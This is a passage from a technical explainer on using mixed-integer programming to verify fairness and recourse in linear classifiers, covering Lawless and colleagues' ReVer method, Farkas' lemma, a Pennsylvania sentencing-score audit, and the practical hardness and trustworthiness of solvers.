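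Rules that link features can make a question hard even when it has only one inequality. If all the rules have the form "a and b cannot both be true", and every feature is worth one point, finding the highest valid score is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard. The table of totals does not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the rules and not from the size of the weights.

Lawless and colleagues identify a set of rules that avoids the problem, which is why their check on whether people can obtain a different decision could leave most features fractional. The unknowns are a person's features and the changes to them, with one inequality for the final score. Their Theorem 3.2 allows upper and lower bounds that are whole numbers, rules that at most K variables from a list equal 1, and rules that one variable is no larger than another. It makes three assumptions:

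- no variable appears in more than one "at most K" rule;
- the "no larger than" rules do not connect variables that appear in "at most K" rules, even through a chain of other variables;
- the "no larger than" rules do not form a loop.

Under these assumptions, the relaxation has a solution exactly when the original problem does. The verifier can therefore let every integer variable take fractional values and still get the right answer by solving a linear program.

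The proof relies on total unimodularity. A matrix is totally unimodular if every square submatrix has a determinant of 0, 1 or −1. The rules and bounds define a region with flat sides, and each corner is the solution of a square system of equations. Its coordinates are fractions whose denominator is the determinant of such a submatrix. Since the denominator can only be 1 or −1, and the bounds and limits are whole numbers, every corner has whole-number coordinates. Lawless and colleagues prove that their matrix is totally unimodular with a colouring test. For any selection of columns, they colour each column red or blue so that the red and blue sums differ by at most one in every row.

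This covers the rules but not the score inequality, whose weights can be any numbers, so the proof needs one more step. Any fractional solution is a weighted average of corners, and because the score is linear, its score is the same weighted average of the corners' scores. At least one corner therefore scores at least as high as the fractional solution. If the fractional solution satisfies the score inequality, so does that corner, which represents a real person.

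The assumptions exclude some ordinary rules. In the earlier example, the lender awarded points for at most one of savings, job and home. Writing this as three pairwise rules put each variable in two "at most K" rules, and the relaxation was not exact. Replacing them with the single rule s + j + h ≤ 1 satisfies the assumptions. The theorem also doesn't cover the rule hours ≤ 168 × employed, because of the coefficient 168.

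Lawless and colleagues illustrate this last problem with a 0/1 feature whose increase by 1 lowers another feature by 10. The second feature cannot go below 0, and the classifier approves anyone whose first feature is at least 0.5. A person who starts at 0 and 5 can reach approval in the relaxation by making half the change, but cannot make the whole change. (The paper says that this is true of everyone whose second feature is between 5 and 10. It is wrong about a value of exactly 10, where the whole change is possible. The example works if the range stops at 9.)

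A change of class needs two score inequalities, and the averaging argument then fails even if there are no rules at all. In the loan example with a threshold of 18, the unprotected total must be at least 17, so that the applicant gets the loan inside group A, and less than 18, so that the lender refuses it outside. The false violation, a job and half a home, is the average of two real applicants:

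| Applicant | Unprotected total | Approved in group A? | Refused outside group A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| job only | 10 | no | yes |
| job and home | 24 | yes | no |
| average of the two | 17 | yes | yes |

The argument still guarantees that each inequality is satisfied by some real applicant, but not that the same applicant satisfies both. The totals that satisfy both form a thin slice between two parallel planes, and here that slice contains none of the eight corners.

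## Can a person change the decision, and can that be proved?

Recourse is a person's ability to get the decision they want by changing features within their control. Suppose the loan threshold is 17 points, and applicants can open a savings account and find a job but cannot buy a home or change their group. An applicant without a home can reach at most 6 + 10 = 16 points outside group A and 17 inside it. Everyone in group A can therefore get the loan, but applicants outside it who don't own a home never can.

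A claim that someone has recourse is easy to check, because one change that leads to approval is enough, but showing that they have none requires a proof that covers every change they could make.

### The cheapest change for one applicant

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, look for the cheapest set of changes that would get a refused applicant approved. Each changeable feature j has a finite list, or grid, of allowed changes aⱼ₁, aⱼ₂ and so on. The list can be one-sided, since people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Features such as age have no list and stay as they are. For an applicant x, the integer program is:

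minimise Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖvⱼₖ

subject to

Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ ≥ −g(x),

aⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖvⱼₖ for every changeable feature j,

zⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ = 1 for every changeable feature j,

every zⱼ and vⱼₖ equal to 0 or 1.

The variable vⱼₖ is 1 if the applicant makes the k-th change to feature j, and zⱼ is 1 if the applicant leaves that feature alone. The last equation makes the solver choose exactly one of these options, and the equation above it sets aⱼ to the size of the chosen change. Only the inequality involves the classifier. Since g(x) is negative for a refused applicant, −g(x) is the number of points the applicant is short, and the changes must add at least that many. The user computes the constant cⱼₖ for every entry in the grid beforehand, so the cost of a change can be any function of its size.

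For example, take an applicant outside group A who has a job but no savings and no home. The lender also awards 0.1 points for each weekly working hour, and this applicant works 20 hours, which gives 12 points in total. The grid contains three changes:

| Change | Points gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| open a savings account | 6 | 3 |
| work 10 more hours | 1 | 1 |
| work 20 more hours | 2 | 4 |

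With a threshold of 14, the applicant is 2 points short. Ten more hours are not enough, and the savings account is the lowest-cost change that closes the gap. With a threshold of 21, the applicant is 9 points short, but all the available changes together add only 8. The program then has no solution, which proves that this applicant has no recourse within the allowed changes.

That proof didn't need a solver. If features can change independently, you can take the best change for each feature and add up the points. Ustun and colleagues use the same argument to show that replacing a continuous range with a grid cannot affect whether recourse exists, as long as the grid includes both ends of the range. The solver is needed to find the easiest combination of changes, which is a knapsack problem, and to handle rules that link the changes. For instance, "change at most one feature from the set S"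 becomes Σ(1 − zⱼ) ≤ 1, with the sum over the features in S.

Such links can also make the grid misleading. Suppose the applicant could work up to 10 more hours in each of two jobs, but no more than 15 in total. If the grid for each job contains only 0 and 10, the solver can add at most 10 hours, because 20 would exceed the limit. The applicant could actually add 15, so the solver might wrongly report that there is no recourse. A grid that includes 5 hours avoids this.

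To save time, Ustun and colleagues drop every change that would lower the score. This shortcut is safe unless a rule requires a change that raises the score to come with one that lowers it.

### Recourse that exists only on paper

A classifier can technically offer recourse while demanding an absurd change, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million. To expose such cases, Ustun and colleagues measure each change by how many percentiles it moves the person within the population, then find the set of changes that minimizes the largest shift. If that minimum is 25 percentiles, every way to get approved moves at least one feature by at least that much. A single audit with loose limits on the changes then shows how many people would have recourse under any stricter limit.

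"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" uses a different cost function to produce advice for a refused applicant. It adds up the changes across features and assigns a higher cost to a move from the 90th to the 95th percentile than to one from the 50th to the 55th. (The printed formula lacks an absolute value, so every increase would have a negative cost.) After each solution, a new constraint excludes that combination of features and the solver runs again. The result is a list of alternatives called a flipset. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and a flipset would add changes that could reverse it.

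The three experiments used credit data and CPLEX 12.8, a 2018 version of the solver. For each person, CPLEX took less than 0.1 seconds to find the easiest way to change the decision or prove that there was none, so speed was not an obstacle even then.

The first experiment covered 30,000 credit card customers with 16 features. Ustun and colleagues trained logistic regression models with nine strengths of a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The penalty had little effect on the test error. With weak penalties, everyone had recourse, but stronger ones removed changeable features from the model and left some people without recourse, while the median cost for the others rose from 0.20 to 0.39. They traced the lack of recourse to a feature that records whether a customer has ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could replace it with one that records only recent defaults, so that its value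 can eventually change.

The second experiment compared two models trained on Give Me Some Credit, a data set of 150,000 people with ten features. One model's training data left out the 14,380 people under 35, much as real credit data often contain too few young adults. Both models approved 10 per cent of people. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the model trained on everyone and 0.66 under the model trained without them.

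For one 28-year-old, the flipset had four entries under the model trained on everyone and one under the other model. One change in the longer list was to go from having no payments 60 to 89 days late to having one. The program considers a change only if it raises the score, so this model scores the applicant higher for paying late. Recourse in this sense means changing the model's decision, and following the advice may not make anyone a better borrower. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that a flipset can harm a customer by helping them get a loan they can't repay.

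The last experiment used 1,000 German loan applicants and a model that did not use gender. The difficulty of recourse could still differ between men and women with the same actual outcome and a similar predicted risk. This is only an illustration on a small data set, but it shows how recourse differs from the fairness property in the earlier sections. A model without gender passes the test of changing only the gender, because its decision stays the same, but men and women may still differ in the features that are hard to change.

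### From one person to everyone in a region

These audits cover only the people in the data. Kothari and colleagues call a prediction "fixed" if the person cannot change it, and their method also tests one person at a time. A lender might want to know whether any possible applicant has a fixed prediction, or whether everyone in a group does. Lawless and colleagues cite press reporting on a British model for allocating donor livers that excluded all young patients, however ill.

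The ReVer (Region Verification) method classifies regions of the feature space. A region is responsive if everyone in it has recourse and confined if nobody does, though many regions are neither.

To find an unfair pair, the solver looks for two inputs that satisfy a list of constraints. Finding a person without recourse, whose prediction is fixed, is different because the solver would have to look for an input for which every possible change fails. A MILP can express that some change works, but it has no direct way to express that none does.

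Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities published in 1902, solves this problem when the variables are continuous. For any system of inequalities Ax ≤ b, exactly one of these statements is true:

- some x satisfies all the inequalities;
- there are multipliers y ≥ 0, one for each inequality, with Aᵀy = 0 and b·y = −1.

The multipliers prove that the system has no solution. If we multiply each inequality by its multiplier and add the results, the left side cancels and the right side is −1, which gives the impossible statement 0 ≤ −1. Such multipliers exist for every system without a solution, which is the less obvious half of the lemma. So no change works exactly when such multipliers exist, and a solver can search for them.

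In the loan example with a threshold of 17, let g and h be the group and home features, which applicants cannot change, and let s and j be savings and job after any changes. For an applicant outside group A without a home to get the loan, all of these inequalities would have to hold:

| Inequality | Meaning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −g − 6s − 10j − 14h ≤ −17 | the lender approves | 1 |
| s ≤ 1 | at most one point on the savings feature's 0/1 scale | 6 |
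| j ≤ 1 | the same for the job | 10 |
| g ≤ 0 | outside group A | 1 |
| h ≤ 0 | no home | 14 |

With these multipliers, the left sides add up to zero and the right sides to −17 + 6 + 10 = −1. Since 0 ≤ −1 is impossible, nobody in this region has recourse, whatever savings or job they start with. For applicants in group A, the fourth inequality becomes g ≤ 1 and the right sides add up to 0. That gives no contradiction, and these applicants can reach 17 points.

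### Searching for the region and its proof together

If the user has already chosen a region, the multipliers are the only unknowns, and finding them is a linear program. ReVer also has to find the region. It looks for a box, which has a lower bound lⱼ and an upper bound uⱼ for each feature j, such as "aged 18 to 25 with no home".

In the loan example, the last two inequalities become g ≤ p and h ≤ q, where p and q are the box's unknown upper bounds. With multipliers y₁ to y₅, the condition b·y = −1 is now

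−17y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + p·y₄ + q·y₅ = −1.

The solver chooses both the bounds and the multipliers, so the last two terms are products of variables. That makes the constraint quadratic, and because ReVer also requires the bounds to be whole numbers, the problem is an MIQCP.

The multipliers can't be constants because the right values depend on the box. With a threshold of 20, applicants without a home have no recourse in either group, since they can reach at most 17 points. For a box that includes both groups, the multipliers in the table give −20 + 6 + 10 + 1 = −3, so the solver has to divide them all by 3. For a box with only the applicants outside group A, it has to divide them by 4.

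A quadratic equation like this is not convex, but Gurobi 9.0, which Lawless and colleagues used, accepts such constraints.

Among all confined boxes, ReVer finds the one that maximises

Σⱼ (uⱼ − lⱼ)/(Uⱼ − Lⱼ),

where Lⱼ and Uⱼ are the limits of feature j in the whole region. For 0/1 features, this simply counts how many features the box leaves free. The largest confined box in the loan example has size 2 with a threshold of 17, because it fixes the group and the home, and size 3 with a threshold of 20, because it fixes only the home. The measure keeps the objective linear, but it says nothing about how many real people are in the box.

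If the largest confined box is the entire region, nobody in the region has recourse. If there is no confined box, everyone has recourse, because even one person without recourse would form a small confined box. For continuous features, the whole-number bounds limit this conclusion to values with a chosen number of decimal places.

The printed program does not require the box to contain a valid record. It therefore also counts a box with no valid records, such as one where people belong to no age band, as confined, because nobody in it has recourse. An implementation must add this requirement, which takes only linear constraints.

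Farkas' lemma covers only continuous variables, so ReVer fixes the discrete variables at each combination of values and looks for a separate set of multipliers for each combination, all with the same box. Theorem 3.2 of the ReVer paper often lets it treat most or all of these variables as continuous. Where the theorem doesn't apply, the user can still let them take fractional values. A box found to be confined under this relaxation is still confined in reality, where people have fewer options, but a region that looks responsive may not be, because the changes that work could be fractional. In the fairness search, by contrast, the relaxation's reliable answer was "no violation".

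To find further boxes, ReVer requires each new box to lie entirely above or entirely below every earlier one in at least one feature. (The printed constraints contain a sign error. With 0/1 features, they would require the new box to differ on every feature that the old one fixes, so the search could miss confined boxes.)

### How often checks of individual people go wrong

Lawless and colleagues tested ReVer on FICO's credit data, on Give Me Some Credit and on a data set for detecting automated Twitter accounts. They trained a logistic regression model on half of each data set. The regions were groups of people with the same unchangeable features, such as a particular age and number of dependents, and each group had at least five members in the training data. ReVer classified every region:

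| Data set | Features | Regions | Everyone has recourse | Nobody has recourse | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 43 | 155 | 54.2% | 0% | 45.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 23 | 715 | 60.1% | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Twitter accounts | 21 | 20 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |

(The appendix lists only 17 features for Give Me Some Credit.)

They compared these results with three simpler checks, which test selected individuals and assume that the rest of the region is the same. Such a check can declare that everyone has recourse when somebody has a fixed prediction. This happened in the following shares of regions:

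| Individuals tested | FICO | Give Me Some Credit | Twitter accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone in the training data | 37.4% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| 100 random points from the region | 12.3% | 0% | 0% |
| the highest and lowest scores | 16.8% | 2.8% | 0% |

Checking the highest and lowest scores fails because the person with the lowest score may have more features left to improve than someone with a higher score. Testing 100 random points worked well on two of the data sets but missed fixed predictions in about one in eight of the FICO regions.

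The opposite error, declaring that nobody has recourse when somebody does, was rarer. It affected at most 1.1 per cent of regions in the two credit data sets. In the Twitter data set, the error rate was 20 per cent for all three checks, but that is only four regions.

ReVer's error rate is zero in this comparison because the other checks are scored against its answers. The result also depends on counting every possible person, including people who may never apply. In the FICO data, the check based on training data missed fixed predictions in 58 regions, but only about three of those regions contained a person with a fixed prediction in the other half of the data. For Twitter accounts, all three of the missed regions did. Errors affecting real people became more common on all three data sets when Lawless and colleagues skewed the training data towards people with high scores. A lender whose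 future customers resemble its past ones would therefore gain less from the regional proof than one would expect from the 37.4 per cent.

On a computer with an Apple M1 Pro chip, ReVer took an average of 4.67 seconds per region for FICO, 0.13 for Give Me Some Credit and 0.07 for Twitter accounts. Testing 100 random points took 0.74, 0.32 and 0.36 seconds, so the proof was faster on the last two data sets.

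### Who can never be low-risk in Pennsylvania?

ReVer needs the model and the rules for valid inputs but no data about real people, so outsiders can use it to audit a published score. Lawless and colleagues applied it to Pennsylvania's sentencing aid, where a total below 5 points means low risk. They kept age and sex fixed and let everything else change, including the current conviction and all earlier ones. Nobody can undo convictions this way, but they allowed it to test whether age and sex alone can rule out a low-risk rating.

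ReVer found two groups whose members can never be classified as low-risk, whatever their criminal record. One of these groups is men aged 21 to 25.

Because ReVer looks for the largest box, it would have included women of the same age if they were excluded too. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) gives men one point and women none. If the final version does the same and all points are whole numbers, the lowest possible total at that age must be 5 for men and 4 for women, so the single point for being male excludes the men.

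But removing that point might not help them. When the Commission considered a version without gender, it also lowered the start of the typical-risk range from 5 points to 4. Men and women aged 21 to 25 would then both score at least 4, so the women could no longer be rated low-risk, and the men still could not. In the Commission's figures, which used an earlier high-risk threshold of 10, removing gender reduced the share of women rated low-risk from 30.5 to 17.3 per cent and raised the share rated high-risk from 7.9 to 14.0 per cent. The men's ratings did not change. The Commission kept gender in the score largely for this reason.

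It is not obvious how desirable the low-risk rating is, although Lawless and colleagues describe the result as discrimination that keeps these groups from ever receiving a desirable outcome. The rating itself does not shorten anyone's sentence. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, low-risk and high-risk offenders get the same note on their sentencing form, "Additional Information Recommended", and the form does not show which category they are in. Typical-risk offenders get no note. The Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* put about 18 per cent of offenders in the low-risk category and explain that the extra information may help a court identify candidates for alternative sentences. A 22-year-old man with no earlier convictions can't get the note for being low-risk, so he may miss a report that could have helped him.

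The score has six age bands and two sexes, so an auditor could do this audit without an MIQCP by working out the lowest possible total for each of the 12 combinations by hand. ReVer finds the groups without a list of candidates, which is a bigger advantage when there are many unchangeable features.

### Boxes and linear models only

Two boxes were enough for Pennsylvania, but many confined regions are not shaped like boxes. When Lawless and colleagues searched the whole population in each of their three data sets, they stopped after finding 100 confined boxes. Together, the boxes found so far in a search give a lower bound on how much of the feature space has fixed predictions, and developers can use this bound to compare models. However, the boxes may not give a readable description of who is affected.

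Suppose there are 20 unchangeable 0/1 features worth one point each, and people with fewer than 10 of these points have no recourse. One sentence describes this group, but covering it takes at least 167,960 confined boxes. There are that many combinations of exactly nine points, and no confined box can contain two of these combinations, because it would then also contain someone with at least ten points.

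The method is also limited to linear classifiers. In principle, it could handle any model that a MILP can represent, but Lawless and colleagues expect the MIQCP for many of these models, such as collections of decision trees, to be too large to solve. For a single person, a developer could replace a non-linear model with a linear approximation that is accurate near that person's features. Ustun and colleagues note that using this approximation may find a change that works but cannot prove that none exists.

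## How large a problem can be solved in practice?

The hardness results concern the worst case, and the number of features is a poor predictor of how long a particular proof will take. John and colleagues timed their verifier on four data sets, and a model with eight features took hundreds of times longer to verify than one with nine.

### The published timings

For each data set, John and colleagues trained two logistic regression models with the default settings of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. They trained one model on the original data. For the other, they first set the protected attributes to 0 in every training record, which they call masking. Similar inputs could differ only in protected attributes, and the verifier ran on a 32-core machine:

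| Data set | Features | Protected attributes | Original model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 20 | sex and marital status | violation, 226.2 s | no violation, 229.0 s |
| Adult (census incomes) | 8 | race | violation, 47.3 s | no violation, 48.7 s |
| Fraud Detection | 9 | ethnicity | violation, 0.163 s | no violation, 0.101 s |
| Credit | 10 | gender, ethnicity | violation, 106.8 s | no violation, 79.1 s |

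Masking hardly affected test accuracy, which fell from 76 to 74.8 per cent for German Credit, rose from 86 to 88 per cent for Credit, and did not change for the other two datasets.

The random test that missed the violation in the original German Credit model took 1.8 minutes, about half as long as the verifier.

Every original model has a violation and no masked model does. The result for the masked models can be proved without a solver. Training minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty on the squared weights. If a feature is 0 in every training record, its weight has no effect on the errors and only adds to the penalty, so training sets it to zero. A classifier that gives the protected attributes zero weight cannot treat two people differently because of them. For German Credit, the verifier took 229 seconds to prove that there was no violation, which inspecting the weights would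 also have shown.

The results for the original models were almost as predictable. According to the caption of the results table, they are for "the relaxed problem". If all unprotected features may take fractional values, their total contribution to the score can be anything between its minimum and maximum, so the verifier only has to check whether this interval overlaps the window below the threshold. They always overlap if the protected attributes can change the score and the classifier accepts at least one input and rejects at least one. For 20 features, this check takes a few dozen multiplications.

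The violations that John and colleagues report can still be real, and anyone can check one by computing two scores. The exact versions of these problems may also have been easy to solve. Age and weekly working hours each take dozens of values, so the possible totals lie close together and one probably falls in the window.

The running times may depend mostly on the number of solver runs, because the algorithm runs the solver once for each combination of the selected discrete features. As printed in the paper, it tries every combination before it answers, even if the first one contains a violation. This would explain why German Credit and Adult took almost equally long with and without a violation, and why Adult took so much longer than Fraud Detection. But the paper does not list the combinations, so this explanation is a guess.

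The recourse experiments kept whole-number variables. Those by Ustun and colleagues took less than 0.1 seconds per person, and those by Lawless and colleagues took less than five seconds per region on average, but each query covered only one person or one region.

### Small scores that defeat plain branch and bound

Suppose a lender gives 2 points for each of seven yes-or-no features and 1 point for belonging to group A, and approves loans at 8 points. Group membership changes a decision only if the other features add up to exactly 7, so the verifier has to decide whether

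2x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 2x₇ = 7

has a solution in zeros and ones. It has none, because the left side is always even.

This is an example of Jeroslow's integer program, which Hosseini (2026), in *U-Examples*, a survey of worst cases for optimisation algorithms, calls the cleanest instance on which branch and bound fails. As long as the solver has set at most three features to 1 and at most three to 0, fractional values of the others can still bring the total to 7, and the solver has to split the region again. There are 69 such regions, and the whole search examines 139. For an odd number of features n, the number of regions is

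2·C(n + 1, (n + 1)/2) − 1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 31 features, this comes to about 1.2 billion. The earlier example with 101 features worth 2 points each is the same program, and its full search would need about 8 × 10²⁹ regions.

The difficulty comes from splitting on one feature at a time. Hosseini points out that the search ends after three regions if the first split is instead between applicants with at most three of the seven features and those with at least four. The first group has at most 6 points and the second at least 8, so no applicant can have 7.

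Hosseini also notes that in related optimisation problems, the solver finds the best solution early and spends the rest of the search proving that nothing better exists. A verifier may likewise find a violating pair within seconds if there is one, but need far longer to prove that there is none.

### What solvers do before they branch

Modern solvers simplify a problem before starting branch and bound, a step called presolving. Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues (2014) say that presolving sometimes determines whether a problem can be solved at all. Their paper, *Multi-Row Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming*, describes the methods in Gurobi.

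One of the simplest steps is to divide a constraint by the greatest common divisor of its coefficients, as Berthold (2024) explains in *Presolving*. As in the example with 101 features, dividing the equation in Jeroslow's program by 2 leaves a fraction on the right, which rules out an integer solution. The same step works for the original loan score with a threshold of 18, where the verifier needs 6s + 10j + 14h = 17 and dividing by 2 gives 8.5 on the right. Plain branch and bound needed seven regions to rule out a solution to this equation.

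With a threshold of 19, the total has to be 18, and dividing by 2 gives 3s + 5j + 7h = 9. This equation is not obviously impossible, but solvers can also use probing, which sets a variable to 0 and then to 1 and works out the consequences. If h = 1, then 3s + 5j has to equal 2, which is impossible because s and j are each 0 or 1. If h = 0, then 3s + 5j has to equal 9, but it can be at most 8. Neither value of h works, so there is no violation.

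Berthold's lecture also shows how a solver tightens a loose constraint. If x₁ and x₂ can each be 0 or 1, then 1 ≤ 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3 holds only when exactly one of them is 1. The solver reduces the coefficients and limits step by step until the constraint reads x₁ + x₂ = 1. It can then replace x₂ with 1 − x₁ and drop the constraint.

Presolving can also strengthen a weak encoding, so the user does not always have to find the best one by hand. Achterberg and colleagues describe a step that would merge the earlier example's three pairwise rules on savings, job and home into a single rule.

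These steps depend on patterns that the solver can detect. Suppose ten features are worth 1,000 points each, another ten are worth 1,001 each, and the group is worth 1. With a threshold of 10,501, a violation needs the features to total exactly 10,500. No violation exists, because ten features give at most 10,010 points and eleven give at least 11,001. But the solver can't show this using a common divisor, since 1,000 and 1,001 share none greater than 1, and plain branch and bound would need about 705,000 regions.

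Cutting planes can still show that the problem is infeasible without branching. If k is the number of features an applicant has, the total is at least 1,000k, so k is at most 10.5. Since k is a whole number, it is at most 10. The total is also at most 1,001k, so k is at least 10.49 and therefore at least 11, which contradicts the first bound.

Whether a problem can be solved in practice depends less on the number of features in the model than on the number of integer variables left after simplification. Simplification removes features with zero weight and features whose values are determined by others. It can also replace a group of features that have equal weights and no rules attached with one integer variable that counts how many of them an applicant has.

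### Rules that hide the best record

Rules between features can make a problem hard even if every feature is worth one point. In *SailSearch*, Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues (2026) built independent set problems of this kind, each with a known best answer.

Written as a points score, the smallest problem tested by Verma and colleagues has 240 categorical features. An applicant can leave each feature blank or choose one of four levels, and each completed feature earns one point. In addition, 3,840 rules each forbid a pair of levels. Exactly one valid record reaches the maximum score of 240. Verma and colleagues ran solvers on this problem 24 times for eight hours each, and the best score they found was 239. On their largest problem, with 999 such features, the best score was 984. They tested 13 solver configurations, including CPLEX.

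A query's difficulty depends on the threshold. The solver can immediately prove that no applicant scores 241 points, because each of the 240 features adds at most one point. But if the threshold is 240, the solver may run for hours without finding the one applicant who qualifies.

The rules in these problems encode a system of equations about odd and even numbers. A specialised program that recognised this structure solved every instance in under 0.08 seconds. Verma and colleagues designed the rules to defeat general solvers, and ordinary rules about age bands or working hours are much less likely to cause those solvers difficulty.

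### Several exact totals at once

Some very hard problems have fewer than a hundred variables. Suppose a lender uses seven points-based scores, each for a different product, all based on the same 60 yes-or-no features, and group membership adds 1 point to each score. The lender wants to know whether group membership could decide all seven applications from the same person. For this to happen, the points from the features must total exactly one less than the threshold on every score, which gives seven equations.

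This is a market split problem. The name comes from the task of dividing a company's retailers between two divisions so that each division gets a fixed share of every product's sales. *GPU accelerated variant of Schroeppel-Shamir's algorithm for solving the market split problem* (Kempke and Koch, 2025) describes the standard test problems, which Cornuéjols and Dawande proposed in 1998. Each problem has m equations in 10(m − 1) variables, with random whole-number coefficients from 0 to 99. The right side of each equation is half the sum of its coefficients, rounded down.

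The relaxation is almost no help in the search, because setting every variable to ½ satisfies each equation to within one half. The window is also very narrow. Kempke and Koch cite an estimate that a random problem has 0.19 solutions on average with four equations and 3.32 with eight, so usually at most a few of the billions or more of combinations are solutions.

Kempke and Koch ran Gurobi 11 on market split problems, using a machine with 72 processor cores and 480 GB of memory. Gurobi took 18 minutes on average to solve problems with seven equations and 60 variables, and it ran out of memory on every larger problem they tried. MIPLIB, a public library of test problems, did not record an optimal solution for one market split problem with eight equations and 70 variables until 2024.

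Specialised methods do better. Verma and colleagues compared four programs on 156 market split problems, with a limit of 24 hours for each:

| Program | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX | branch and bound with cutting planes | 40 |
| Kempke and Koch's | sorted lists of partial sums, checked on a graphics processor | 93 |
| solvediophant | lattice search | 115 |
| Verma and colleagues' | lattice search from several starting points | 130 to 133 |

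Verma and colleagues developed the last program with the help of two AI agents. The team gave CPLEX and both lattice programs two processor cores, while Kempke and Koch's program had 32 cores and a graphics processor.

In lattice search, the program represents every whole-number solution of the equations, including those with values other than 0 and 1, as one known solution plus a whole-number combination of fixed vectors. Each coordinate of a solution adds ¼ to its squared distance from the point (½, …, ½) if the coordinate is 0 or 1, and at least 2¼ otherwise. With n variables, the 0/1 solutions are therefore exactly those at a squared distance of n/4, so the program can abandon a partial combination once every way of completing it would give a larger distance.

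These results make verification look easier than it is, because every problem in the set has a solution and a program only needs to find one. Proving that no violation exists requires searching the whole tree. *Solving the Market Split Problem with Lattice Enumeration* (Wassermann, 2025) reports that Wassermann's program solvediophant found a single solution for problems with up to 130 variables, but could list all solutions, which takes a complete search, only for problems with up to 80. The 80-variable limit is the better guide for a verifier.

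### How much the precision of the weights matters

A single score can encode several equations if its weights have enough digits. If every coefficient is below D, the method Kempke and Koch describe multiplies the second equation by nD, the third by (nD)², and so on, then adds all the equations together. The equations' totals then sit side by side in one long number, and the combined equation has the same 0/1 solutions as the original ones.

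Combining seven equations with 60 variables into one produces weights with up to 25 digits. Computers usually store the weights of a fitted model with about 16 digits, which is enough for four equations with 30 variables but not for five with 40. In 1998, branch and bound took 38 minutes to solve a problem with four equations, while Gurobi 11 took less than a second. Both worked on the separate equations, not the combined one. The limited precision of ordinary models therefore rules out the hardest problems of this kind, but not all hard ones.

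Coefficients with more digits enlarge the table of possible totals, but they can make a problem easier for methods based on lattices. Pataki and Tural (2009), in *Basis Reduction, and the Complexity of Branch-and-Bound*, prove that if the coefficients are random and large enough, branch and bound solves almost all problems without branching, provided that the solver first rewrites them in terms of short, nearly perpendicular vectors. Random problems can be easy even without this step: *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) mentions an earlier proof that the number of regions is usually only polynomial for certain random integer programs.

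### Quadratic problems

Most of the evidence on how large a convex quadratic problem solvers can handle comes from a different task, training a linear regressor that uses only a few features. Vidal and Ferry cite work in which general solvers found provably optimal models for hundreds to a few thousand features. A branch-and-bound program designed for graphics processors reached 100,000 features.

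Categorical features make this training problem harder. Behdin, Benbaki and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling with Categorical Features via Exact Fusion and Sparsity Regularisation*, also make levels with similar effects share one weight. Gurobi solves their problem in minutes with about 100 weights, and their exact method can prove optimality with thousands.

These figures are only a rough guide to verification with a Mahalanobis distance, which is also convex. The special methods exploit structure in the training problem that verification lacks. A distance matrix with an entry for every pair of features also links all the features, so the solver can't split the problem into independent parts.

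The product of two scores is harder to handle because it is not convex and its matrix has an entry for every pair of features with non-zero weights. The encoding with two linear inequalities avoids both problems.

### What the general benchmarks measure

Solvers for linear integer programs do well on much larger problems. Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University tests them on 240 problems from MIPLIB, some with around a million variables. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* reports that, with a two-hour limit, the commercial solver COPT solved 218 of these problems, and the open-source solvers HiGHS and SCIP solved 157 and 128. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* shows similar shares of 91, 65 and 55 per cent in a run from November 2025.

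Several leading solvers are missing from these rankings. Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* reports that IBM and FICO had the results for CPLEX and Xpress removed after a dispute in 2018, and that Gurobi withdrew in 2024. COPT therefore ranks first only among the solvers that still take part.

MIPLIB problems come from many areas, and few resemble a verification query, but they show that size alone is rarely the obstacle. A linear model with 100 features and a few dozen rules is small by MIPLIB standards, so a user can reasonably try a general solver before looking for a specialized method.

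Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* puts the historical speed-up of these solvers at a factor of one trillion. On problems where each additional variable doubles the work, that allows only about 40 more variables. Progress has been slow on market split problems, for example, where branch and bound solved instances with 30 variables in 1998 and Gurobi 11 solved instances with 60.

### What an unfinished run proves

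If a run takes too long, the user can stop it and keep the bound. Suppose that after an hour, the solver has found a similar pair for which a regressor's predictions differ by 8.1, and has proved that no similar pair differs by more than 9.4. Only tolerances δ between these two numbers are still undecided, so a user who needs an answer for δ = 10 already has it.

An unfinished run gives less information about a classifier. If the verifier only checks whether two scores can lie on opposite sides of zero, the solver produces no bound, and stopping early leaves the question open. Minimising the refused applicant's score, as described earlier, is better because it gives a bound even if the run stops early. Suppose the loan threshold is 15 and similar applicants may differ in group and savings. The first relaxation gives a minimum of −7, which proves that nobody who misses the threshold by more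 than 7 points has a similar applicant who gets the loan. A complete search improves the bound to −5.

Sometimes the bound does not improve until the very end. In the example with seven features worth 2 points each, every region that can still reach a fractional total of 7 has a bound of −1. The overall bound therefore stays at −1 until the solver closes the last of these regions, then jumps to 0. A user who stops the solver just before that gets no better bound than the first relaxation gave.

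The user can avoid losing all the work by dividing the population beforehand, for example into age bands, and verifying each part separately. Each completed run is then a proof for its part, even if others never finish. If similar people can have different ages, the user must instead divide the pairs of people, for example by the age of the approved applicant. John and colleagues similarly suggest using their verifier to look for regions where the model is fair by repeatedly narrowing the permitted feature ranges, but they report no experiments on this.

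## Can the solver's answer be trusted as a proof?

Anyone can check a violating pair by hand, but the answer "no violation" can be trusted only if the solver ruled out every region correctly, because one mistake can hide a violation. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says that there is no simple way to check that the answer to a problem with integer variables is optimal, and that the company cannot supply a mathematical proof of optimality.

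### What solvers accept as close enough

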